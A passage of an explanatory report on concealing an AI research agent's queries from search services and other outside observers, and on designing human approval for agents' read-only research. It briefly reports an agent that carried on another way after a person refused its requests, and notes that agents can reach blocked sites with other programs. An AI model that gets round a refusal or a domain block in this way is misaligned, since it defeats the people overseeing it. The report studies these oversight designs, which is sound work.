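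A stricter definition limits the chance that the observer's best guess is right to 1/L, with all answers equally likely at the start. Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, proved upper and lower bounds for this case that differ by only 4L queries. The minimum is roughly:

log₂(1/(Lδ)) + L log₂(δ/ε)

For the same example, their lower bound is 23 queries, so no method could improve greatly on 35.

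They also found a method that takes fewer queries when the observer needs a more precise answer. Suppose the competitor can use the best price only if it knows the price to within £16 either way. The pump maker can halve the range openly three times, because this reveals only that the best price is between £640 and £768, which is too imprecise for the competitor to use. It then divides those £128 into four ranges and runs identical searches in them, for a total of 3 + 3 + 4 × 5 = 26 queries.

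| Method | Queries | What the competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 10 | A £2 range containing the best price |
| Test four pairs, then run one real or fake search | 16 | A £2 range that is right about 99.6% of the time |
| Halve three times, then search four ranges | 26 | Four equally likely £2 ranges within £128 |
| Search four ranges from the start | 35 | Four equally likely £2 ranges within £1,024 |
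| Test every whole-pound price | 1,023 | Nothing about the best price |

Real surveys sometimes give wrong answers. Xu and colleagues show that with such errors, the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to L log₂(δ/ε) + log₂(1/ε) if the asker's result only has to be accurate on average. A high chance of accuracy requires more queries, because the asker has to send extra ones near the true value and copy them in every other range. Here the upper and lower bounds match only up to constants that depend on the error rate and grow without limit as that rate approaches 50%, so the bounds don't give an exact number of queries for the seal.

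### Why research is harder to disguise

An agent that uses each answer to choose its next query needs fewer queries, but those queries reveal the answers. The pump maker's agent does this when it finds Northfield Bank in its results and then searches for the bank's name. If it read the same list of documents about every company, the list would reveal nothing about what it had found, but the agent would read many useless documents and miss anything that wasn't on the list.

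The pump maker can't use the formulas for prices to work out how many extra searches it needs. Xu and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and several of its assumptions fail for open-ended research. Prices lie on a scale with known ends, so one question can halve the possibilities, but no single search halves the possible reasons for reading a loan agreement. Convincing copies are also harder to make than with prices, where adding £256 is enough. And if an observer already gave the rival a 70% chance of being the target and three other companies 10% each, running identical sets of searches on all four would leave those probabilities unchanged.

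The observer may also see the answers. A survey participant doesn't, but a search service does because it supplies them. Tsitsiklis and colleagues discuss a variation in which the database has its own answers but no information about how much weight the asker gives each factor. Similarly, a search service could know all about the rival's debts and patents without knowing which matter more to the pump maker, but it would still know the facts the agent had found.

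The model also assumes that the asker knows exactly what the observer wants to learn. Copied searches hide the price of the seal, but they reveal that the pump maker is about to sell one, which may be all a competitor needs. In a takeover, even early queries can be dangerous because they may name the target long before the agent has worked out what to offer.

Finally, a price search ends after a known number of queries, while a researcher often stops because of what they have found. Suppose the pump maker's agent normally makes 40 private lookups about a possible target but stops after five because the rival's debts are too large. The database operator can't read the lookups, but it can count them and guess that the pump maker has lost interest.

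## How well practical measures conceal an agent's research

Private information retrieval usually requires the database operator's cooperation, so most companies that want to conceal their research must use simpler measures. They can hide who is asking, mix false queries with the real ones, reword the queries, or get the information without sending a query.

### Relays and onion routing

The easiest way to hide who is asking is to send queries through a relay, such as a proxy or a VPN. The search service then sees the relay's address instead of the pump maker's, and the pump maker's internet provider sees only a connection to the relay. But the relay's operator can see both the pump maker's address and the search service it contacts. *SimAttack* (2016) points out that using a relay moves the privacy problem from the search engine to the relay.

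With onion routing, the sender doesn't have to trust any single relay. The sender's computer wraps each message in several layers of encryption and sends it through several relays. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only the next stop. The first relay's operator can therefore see who sent the message, and the last relay's operator can see its destination, but neither can see both.

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed this method in the 1990s. One of them, Michael Reed, later wrote that its purpose was military and intelligence use, including gathering information from public sources. Hiding read-only research was thus one of the original aims. If the Navy had been the network's only user, everyone running a website would have known that visitors from it worked for the Navy, so the network had to carry other people's traffic too. Tor, the network that grew out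 of this work, is open to anyone.

A search engine can still read queries sent through Tor. *On the effectiveness of Anonymizing Networks for Web Search Privacy* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2011) considers a search engine that receives a user's queries through such a network, mixed with other people's. If the engine knows the user's past searches, it can try to pick out that user's new queries.

*SimAttack* tests whether mixing many users' searches together hides who made each one, using the most active users in the AOL logs. The software received two thirds of each user's searches as a known history, then attributed each remaining search to the user whose history had the most similar wording. With 100 users, it traced 36.7% of the searches to the right person. With 15,000 users, it traced 11.9%, while random guessing would have traced less than 0.01%. The share levelled off at around 10%, so adding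 users to an already large crowd gave little extra protection. The same limit may apply when an AI company pools its customers' searches in one account.

Among the 100 users, about three quarters of the searches that the software failed to trace had no words in common with the user's history. The pump maker's first search about merger rules might therefore go untraced, but a search for parts of its own seals would match years of earlier ones. The software also tried to trace each search separately. An agent sends related queries within seconds of each other, so an observer could group them and identify the sender of the whole group from one distinctive product name. The observer may not need a history, since the subjects alone can identify a company, as with the log that covered 11 of a country's 12 pump makers.

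Oh, Li and Hopper (2017) showed in *Fingerprinting Keywords in Search Queries over Tor* that patterns in encrypted Tor traffic can reveal search terms to someone watching the user's connection, such as the user's internet provider. Tor also slows browsing, and some websites block it. If the agent uses a search account in the pump maker's name, the secret key sent with each search identifies the company whatever route the search takes.

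### TrackMeNot and the attacks on it

TrackMeNot, a browser extension introduced in 2006, hides a user's real searches among decoys but doesn't hide who is searching. It starts with phrases from news feeds and lists of popular searches, sends them at random, and gradually replaces them with phrases from the search results. It also clicks on some results and can send a burst of decoys when the user makes a real search. *TrackMeNot* (2011) explains that anonymity tools try to break the link between users and their queries, whereas decoys make the link less valuable by diluting it. The extension was last updated in November 2019, according to *The search engine deceiver* (2025).

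Several groups have tried to separate the decoy searches sent by the browser extension TrackMeNot from users' real ones. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena simulated 60 AOL users running the extension and trained standard software on each user's previous two months of searches. The software found every real search for some users but less than 10% for others.

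*TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan, 2012) describes a way to separate real searches from decoys without using the person's search history. The method groups searches by meaning and assumes that the largest group is real. This worked over a single day because people often search for several related things in a row, while randomly chosen decoys are rarely related. Over several days, the decoys formed large groups of their own. The test involved only three people.

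| Attack | What the observer knew | Real searches found | Share of the searches it picked that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peddinti and Saxena | Two months of history | 48.9% | Not given, but it mistook only 0.02% of decoys for real searches |
| *SimAttack* | Two thirds of each user's searches | 36.8% | 62.4% |
| *SimAttack* | The same, plus the news feeds behind the decoys | 45.3% | 87.1% |
| Al-Rfou' and colleagues, one day | No history | 15% and 25% | 100% |
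| Al-Rfou' and colleagues, several days | No history | 19% and 7% | 87% and 13% |

Sending more decoys didn't reduce the share of real searches that *SimAttack* found, although it made the software mistake more decoys for real searches. The software was also effective against GooPIR, a program that joins each real query to several false ones in a single search. With seven false queries, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time, but the software picked out the real query at least 50.6% of the time.

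An agent would probably be easier to detect than these users were. It may send a dozen closely related queries in a minute, which would form an obvious group among decoys about sport and celebrities.

Later decoy generators are designed to be harder to detect. In *Distortion Search*, Mivule and Hopkinson (2025) mix real and false words in the same query, as in "Honda, 2014, Barack Obama". Their preliminary results suggest that this might let users hide the purpose of a search without the search engine's help. However, the search engine also returns results for the false words, which could easily mislead an agent that chooses its next step from the results.

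Decoy searches can also help an observer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested software that adds neutral searches at chosen hours to a person's activity record to disrupt an observer's inferences. The added searches raised one inference method's correct answers from 16 to 18. An observer who could identify the added searches would recover the original answers exactly.

### Decoys written by a language model

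Jeong and colleagues tested a newer kind of decoy against their attack on encrypted traffic. A language model writes decoy requests on subjects related to the user's. For a request about Swahili food, it might add one about Italian cuisine. The agent researches all of them at the same time and gives the user only the answer to the real request. Each decoy therefore produces a full set of related visits, which avoids the main weakness that Al-Rfou' and colleagues exploited.

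The table shows how well the observer reconstructed the real request, using the same four scores as before.

| Defence | Function | Type of source | Meaning | Specificity | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1 |
| One decoy | 0.61 | 0.615 | 0.42 | 0.545 | 2 |
| Five decoys | 0.565 | 0.59 | 0.395 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Five decoys, with all site visits shuffled | 0.65 | 0.695 | 0.465 | 0.57 | 6 |
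| No decoys, only a tenth of the sites | 0.61 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 | 1 |

Jeong and colleagues report that their defences weakened the attack by 29% on average. That matches the average fall across these four scores and two others when the agent uses five decoys, so this much protection requires six times as much research. Most of the benefit comes from the first decoy. The observer did better when the visits were shuffled, perhaps by chance, although shuffling was meant to strengthen the defence.

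The 29% figure understates the decoys' effect in one way, because decoys cannot realistically lower an observer's score to zero. Even an observer who saw only 2% of the sites got partial credit. Measured against that observer's score, five decoys removed about half of the advantage of seeing every site.

An observer who expects decoys could sort the sites by subject and reconstruct all six requests. The observer would then have to work out which request was real, but decoys on related subjects would still reveal the general area of the research.

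Jeong and colleagues also chose some decoys to suit an invented person whose traits conflicted with the user's. This reduced the median accuracy of guesses about the user's work by 24% and about demographic traits by 8%. It made no difference to guesses about behaviour.

Nobody seems to have tested these decoys and TrackMeNot's against the same observer. The decoys written by a language model are probably more convincing, but the 29% figure isn't evidence of this, because it comes from an observer who sees site names rather than search terms.

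### Fewer distinctive sources

An agent can also avoid websites that reveal its purpose. Jeong and colleagues suggest that it use general sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, or information already in its model, whenever these are good enough.

Cutting the number of sites to a tenth hindered the observer about as much as five decoys did, without the extra agent runs that decoys require. A language model rated the usefulness of the agent's reports at 8.54, compared with 8.55 when every site was available. The rating fell to 7.65 only when 2% of the sites remained.

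Visiting fewer sites therefore looks like a better first step than adding decoys. But the sites that the agent most needs may also be the most revealing. The pump maker can't value its rival without the rival's accounts, and Wikipedia is unlikely to mention the rival's loan from Northfield Bank. An overall rating may not show that a report has missed one important fact, such as that loan.

Neither defence stopped the attack. Jeong and colleagues call full network protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity network, the only robust safeguard. They assumed in their experiments that the user had no such protection, so they didn't measure how well it works.

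### Changing the words

A search service receives the text of an agent's queries even when website names are hidden from the network. Gurung and colleagues tried to make the queries less revealing by telling the agent to protect privacy, training it to do so, or removing names before each search.

Instructions had mixed results. For the small model Qwen3-4B, they reduced headline leakage from 34.0% to 25.5%, mainly because the agent sent fewer web queries, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 48.7% to 44.5%. Instructions made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash but reduced leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B, the best performer of the six models, which still solved 60.8% of its tasks.

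Training worked much better for Qwen3-4B. The researchers rewarded the agent for finding the right documents and penalised it for queries likely to reveal private facts. Headline leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the share of tasks solved rose to 58.1%. The agent leaked less because it changed what it typed, even though it sent more web queries per task (5.1, up from 3.8). The share of queries naming the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

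In one task, the untrained agent searched for the password policy of MediConn, an invented company, and the resulting fall in unauthorised access attempts. The trained agent asked how such policies affect access attempts in healthcare systems generally. But it had named MediConn in an earlier query about security policy, and the observer partly recovered a private fact.

Intent leakage fell by much less than the headline measure, especially with Claude Opus 4.7 as the observer and judge.

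| Measure | Before training | After privacy training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline leakage, StepFun | 34.0% | 6.5% | 81% |
| Intent leakage, StepFun | 51.1% | 24.2% | 53% |
| Headline leakage, Opus | 52.0% | 14.3% | 73% |
| Intent leakage, Opus | 96.3% | 75.7% | 21% |

The training method helps explain the difference. The penalty depended on whether an observer could recover private facts, not whether it could guess the research question. The agent learned to leave out company names and figures, but it still had to ask about the subject. The 6.5% is therefore of little use to a company worried about revealing its plans. The 75.7% may be too high, since Opus may have judged guesses more generously, but it comes from a sample of 100 tasks in which the stronger observer usually recognised the question.

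Removing names from queries is simpler and requires no training. Deleting only the names that the agent had seen in private files reduced the untrained agent's headline leakage to 11.6% without reducing the share of tasks solved. Deleting every recognised name reduced leakage to 3.8%, but the agent solved only 42.5% of tasks. Combining this stricter version with privacy training reduced leakage to 1.1%, and the agent solved 52.6% of tasks. Intent leakage fell to 4.7%, but only StepFun judged this test.

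Deleting names from queries would probably hurt the pump maker's research more than the benchmark suggests, because Gurung and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent could solve them without leaking. The pump maker's agent can safely search for change-of-control clauses if it leaves out the rival's name, but that search won't find the rival's contract.

The researchers trained only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and used only one agent program. Privacy training also reduced leakage in OLMo-3-7B, from 25.9% to 9.0%, but leakage in Gemma-3-4B rose from 0.7% to 3.7% because the untrained version hardly ever searched the web and solved only 7.4% of its tasks. Larger models may need the training less, since Gemma4-31B, given instructions but no privacy training, leaked less and solved more tasks than the trained Qwen3-4B.

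### Local copies and bulk requests

An agent can keep its queries from outside observers by searching a local copy of the data. For example, the pump maker could download every listed company's filings each night and have its agent search them on its own computers. The provider of the filings would see the same download whether or not the pump maker planned a bid. This works only if the routine began earlier for other reasons. If the downloads started the week after the board first discussed a takeover, their timing would be a clue.

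The copy can be out of date. Suppose the rival publishes eight important documents a year at random times. If the copy is refreshed every 30 days, there is about a 27% chance on any given day that it lacks at least one new document. A nightly refresh reduces the chance to about 1%, but the company has to pay for more downloads. If a director checks the live page just before making an offer, that single visit could reveal the interest that using the copy had hidden.

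A copy also contains only what somebody thought to collect. The terms of the rival's Northfield Bank loan may be missing from its filings, for example, but could be on the bank's website. The pump maker could build its own index of the web to cover more sources, but its crawler would have to visit each site. A crawler that visited only pump makers and their banks would reveal the subject of the research.

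If a paid database doesn't allow full downloads, the agent could request more records than it needs. Suppose the country has 12 large pump makers, including the one planning the bid. If the agent requests the loan agreements of all 11 others, and the database operator already considered them equally likely targets, the operator has a one in 11 chance of guessing the target. At £50 per agreement, this costs £550 instead of £50. The operator still learns that the pump maker is interested in its competitors' loans, and a later query about only one of them would undo the protection.

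### Comparing the measures

None of these measures hides the task from an outside model provider. If the pump maker runs the model in-house, it can combine measures against the other observers, for example by searching a local copy first and sending the remaining queries through a relay.

| Measure | Observers it works against | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN or proxy | Internet provider; websites and search services that know only the address | Not measured for agents | The relay's operator sees the traffic |
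| Tor | The same, plus any single relay | *SimAttack* still traced 12% to 37% of searches | Slow; some sites block it |
| Pooled account | Search services and websites | Not measured | The AI company sees every customer's research |
| TrackMeNot | Search services | Observers with a search history still found 37% to 49% of real searches | Extra searches |
| Language-model decoys | Internet providers and other network observers | Attack scores 29% lower with five decoys | Five extra agent runs |
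| Fewer sites | Network observers and the sites avoided | Function score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 with a tenth of the sites | May miss specialised facts |
| Privacy instructions | Search services | Headline leakage fell from 34.0% to 25.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 9.7% to 1.9% in Gemma4-31B | Three to four percentage points fewer tasks solved |
| Privacy training | Search services | Headline leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%; intent leakage from 51.1% to 24.2% | Requires a model that the company can train |
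| Privacy training and removal of all names | Search services | Headline leakage of 1.1%; intent leakage of 4.7% | Tasks solved fell from 58.1% to 52.6% |
| Local copy | Search services, websites and network observers | Not measured | Out-of-date or missing documents; storage |
| Bulk request | Database operators | Not measured | Higher fees; the general subject stays visible |

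## Whether read-only research should need approval

A company can also control which queries its agent sends by requiring a person to approve some of them. Most agent software asks for approval before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, but lets the agent read with few interruptions.

### How developers separate reading from acting

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual design as a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It rates risk by whether the action is reversible and how much damage a mistake would do.

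Developers differ over what counts as a low-risk read. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* covers custom versions of ChatGPT that call outside services. Unless the developer specifies otherwise, ChatGPT treats GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, as non-consequential and all other requests as consequential. It must ask the user before every consequential action, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, but the user can choose "always allow" for GET requests. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar default, and Microsoft tells developers to mark any action with side effects in the external system as consequential.

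Under either default, searching a loan database for the rival's name counts as a read if the database accepts GET requests. Some databases require a POST request for searches, in which case the same search counts as consequential even though it reveals the same words.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, counts a tool as read-only if it doesn't modify its environment (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The agent's software may then run the tool without asking the user to confirm. A separate label marks tools that reach outside parties. A web search tool would have both labels, but for the second, the blog mainly suggests checking what comes back for untrustworthy content, not what the agent sends.

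In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files in the user's working folder without asking but asks before it searches the web or fetches a page, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic says this model by default allows "read-only HTTP requests" but blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses. It might therefore stop a search containing the £40 million figure from the pump maker's board paper, but it would probably allow one about change-of-control clauses.

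In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on frequent permission prompts. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a browser on OpenAI's servers, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser.

### The case for free reading

Supporters of letting agents read without approval argue that reads are numerous, use few resources and are mostly harmless. An agent's main advantage is that it can choose its next question based on the last answer, and it would lose this if it had to wait for a person's approval each time.

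Requiring approval could cause a long delay. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people typically took 16 seconds to judge an agent's request from a short description, and 33 to 39 seconds when they could also see the relevant history. At those speeds, approving 70 page visits would take between 19 and 45 minutes.

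Frequent prompts can also train people to click yes, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless. A blog post by the vendor Hyrax gives more direct evidence. In a test of dangerous commands, people blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Anthropic published its data to justify making auto mode the default.

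If that decline is typical, a director who had approved 60 harmless lookups would probably not notice that the 61st revealed the bid. The director might also become careless about approving purchases and messages, or turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, actions had run on automatic approval, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of prompts per session.

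### The case against free reading

The opposing argument is that a query sends information to someone. A search service receives the pump maker's question just as the rival would receive a letter. A company can often cancel an order or restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a question the service has already received. If the need for approval depends on whether an action can be undone, a revealing query should count as consequential even though it changes nothing on the server.

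Claude Code makes one exception for a similar reason. According to Anthropic, it asks for approval before opening a file at a network address on Windows, because doing so can send the user's login credentials to the computer at that address.

Suppose the pump maker's agent makes 40 lookups and then asks a director to approve an acquisition offer. The director refuses, and the rival never receives the offer. But the approval step came too late to keep the plan secret, because the search service still has the question about change-of-control clauses and the loan database still has a record of the agreement the agent opened. If somebody has already bought the rival's shares in expectation of a bid and the pump maker changes its mind next year, it may have to pay more.

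Supporters of letting agents read without approval can reply that the director needed the research to make the decision. That justifies some research before approval, but not every query the agent might find useful.

### A decision rule for queries

A company could compare the value of an answer with the risk of asking for it. A query is worth sending if:

expected gain from the answer > direct cost + (chance of being observed × chance of correct inference × loss if the plan is known)

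A search service always receives the query, so "observed" here means seen by someone who could use the information. The table applies the rule to invented numbers.

| | Current price of steel | Rival's change-of-control clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the answer | £20 | £60,000 |
| Direct cost | £0.10 | £50 |
| Chance of being observed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the query reveals the plan | 2% | 45% |
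| Loss if the plan is known | £500 | £5 million |
| Expected loss from disclosure | £0.50 | £112,500 |
| Worth sending? | Yes | No |

The 45% comes from the earlier takeover example, in which this query raised an observer's estimate of a bid from 5% to 50%.

Asking a director about the steel price would be wasteful. If the director's time costs £100 an hour, a 33-second decision costs about 90p, which is more than the 50p it could save.

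The "no" for the second query applies only to sending it by that route. If the pump maker already downloads every listed company's filings each night, its agent could look for the clauses in that copy. If this reduces the chance of being observed to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to £4,500 and the research is worth doing. The gain should also include only what the company can't learn more safely, so the search adds almost nothing if its lawyers already have the loan agreement.

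The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of being observed on the open web were 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected loss would be £11,250 and the agent should send the query. The rule also leaves out the harm from a wrong inference, such as a newspaper report of a bid the company never planned.

### Why checking queries one at a time fails

An observer's chance of inferring correctly depends on what they have already seen, because pieces of information can reveal more together than separately (the mosaic effect). On the table's figures for the takeover, each percentage point added to an observer's estimated probability of a bid costs the pump maker £2,500 on average.

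On its own, the search for the merger rules raises that estimate from 1% to 4%, which costs £7,500. After the other two lookups, the same search raises it from 50% to 80%, which costs £75,000. A reviewer who sees only the pending query would underestimate the cost tenfold. The error could be even larger if a trader buys shares only when more than two thirds sure of a bid, because the first two lookups might do no harm while the third would trigger the purchase.

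Hossain and colleagues tested a similar problem with agents' actions. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Two thirds of these violations were visible only when the request was read together with earlier steps.

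| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each display. The experiment covered files, messages and purchases, not searches. Searches are probably harder to review because the reviewer has to imagine what a stranger would infer from them, rather than compare an action with an instruction.

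Automated reviewers can also lack the agent's earlier queries. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code asks a second model to review an action, it leaves out earlier read-only lookups such as file reads and searches. If those include web searches, the second model can't assess what a series of them would reveal.

### Designs between free reading and full approval

A company could ask a person to approve a research plan once, before the agent sends anything outside. The plan would list the subjects, the companies and the sources. People seem to read plans more carefully than single prompts, since Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. However, they may reject a plan because it is poor work rather than risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that approvals of whole plans give people more information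 than approvals of single commands but are much rarer.

Approval has to come before the agent sends its queries. Claude Code's plan mode asks the user to approve proposed changes after it has done its research, so it would not prevent disclosure during the research. A plan approved beforehand also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the rival's loan from Northfield Bank, so the agent would need to ask again when its research moved to a new subject.

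A simpler option is to limit named targets. The pump maker could make its agent ask before searching for the rival by name or visiting the rival's website. This would catch many of the most revealing queries with few approval prompts, but it would miss the search for merger rules, which contains no names. Claude Code already lets users restrict page visits by domain, although Anthropic warns that an agent allowed to run commands can still reach a blocked site with another program. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued another way.

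How well an approval rule works also depends on how people respond to the prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent. The agent still took 148 actions that went too far, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

A limit on the whole stream of queries deals with the mosaic effect directly. The software would keep a running estimate of how much an observer could infer and stop the agent when the estimate became too high. Gurung and colleagues used a training penalty that also took earlier queries into account, which helped reduce leakage. The limit would have to cover everything one observer can see. If the finance and legal departments ran separate agents through the same search account, each agent could stay below its limit while the account as a whole revealed the bid.

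The Model Context Protocol blog mentions a cruder version, which blocks tools that contact outside parties once the agent has read private data. This would protect the board paper, but not a plan that a director discloses when asking the agent for advice on buying the rival. Tracking where data came from has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks data this way and blocks suspicious actions, which cut one agent's forbidden effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. Such a monitor could catch a search containing a figure from the board paper, but not a general question about merger rules, which contains no private data to track.

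With routing by sensitivity, the agent sends ordinary queries freely, looks up more revealing ones in a local copy or through a pooled account, and asks a person about the few that remain too risky. This matches the decision rule most closely, but the software has to recognise a revealing query. Gurung and colleagues found that a small model did this poorly when given only instructions, so they trained it on 26,734 examples. The choice of route can also reveal information. If the pump maker used a special account only for takeovers, the account's operator could learn something from any search, so the company should send some routine queries through it too.

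| Design | When a person decides | Accounts for earlier queries? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reading | Before the final act | No | Observers may know the plan by then |
| One approved plan | Before the first query | Only those in the plan | The agent may change direction |
| Named targets | Before a query that names one | No | Misses indirect queries |
| Limit on the whole stream | When estimated leakage is too high | Yes | The estimate may be wrong |
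| Routing by sensitivity | Before the riskiest queries | If the software keeps a history | Misjudged queries go out unprotected |
| Full approval | Before every query | If the reviewer sees the history | Slow, and people stop paying attention |

For research on a takeover, having a person approve the plan and then limiting the agent's queries as a whole looks more promising than either letting the agent read freely or requiring approval for every query. But the approval experiments covered other kinds of action, so nobody has shown how well people would judge a research plan by what it reveals to outsiders.

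### When disclosure is useful or owed

Sometimes the asker wants an observer to notice. An investor who hopes a company will open talks may be happy for it to see repeated visits to its investor pages. A customer might compare competing products on a supplier's website, hoping the supplier will offer a discount. Disclosure then counts as a gain in the decision rule instead of a loss.

Searching is a poor way for an investor to signal interest to a company. Anyone can search with almost no effort, so the company has little reason to believe that the interest is serious. The investor also can't control who else sees the queries, whereas a letter reaches only the intended reader and can state what the investor wants. Searches meant to suggest a bid that nobody intends to make could also break laws against market manipulation.

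Public bodies may have a duty to disclose their agents' queries even when they would prefer secrecy. If a tax authority uses an agent to decide whom to investigate, citizens have a legitimate interest in knowing whether it looks people up for political or personal reasons. Publishing the queries immediately could prompt a suspect to destroy evidence or let investors trade on signs of an investigation. The SEC leaves its own visits out of its newer EDGAR logs, which prevents these problems but also keeps the public from checking what its staff looked up.

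An agency could keep a complete log of the agent's queries, give an independent inspector immediate access and publish what it can after the case closes. The log should record who approved the research and why. If the agent uses decoys or a relay to hide its queries from outsiders, the log should identify the real queries so the inspector can follow what the agent did.
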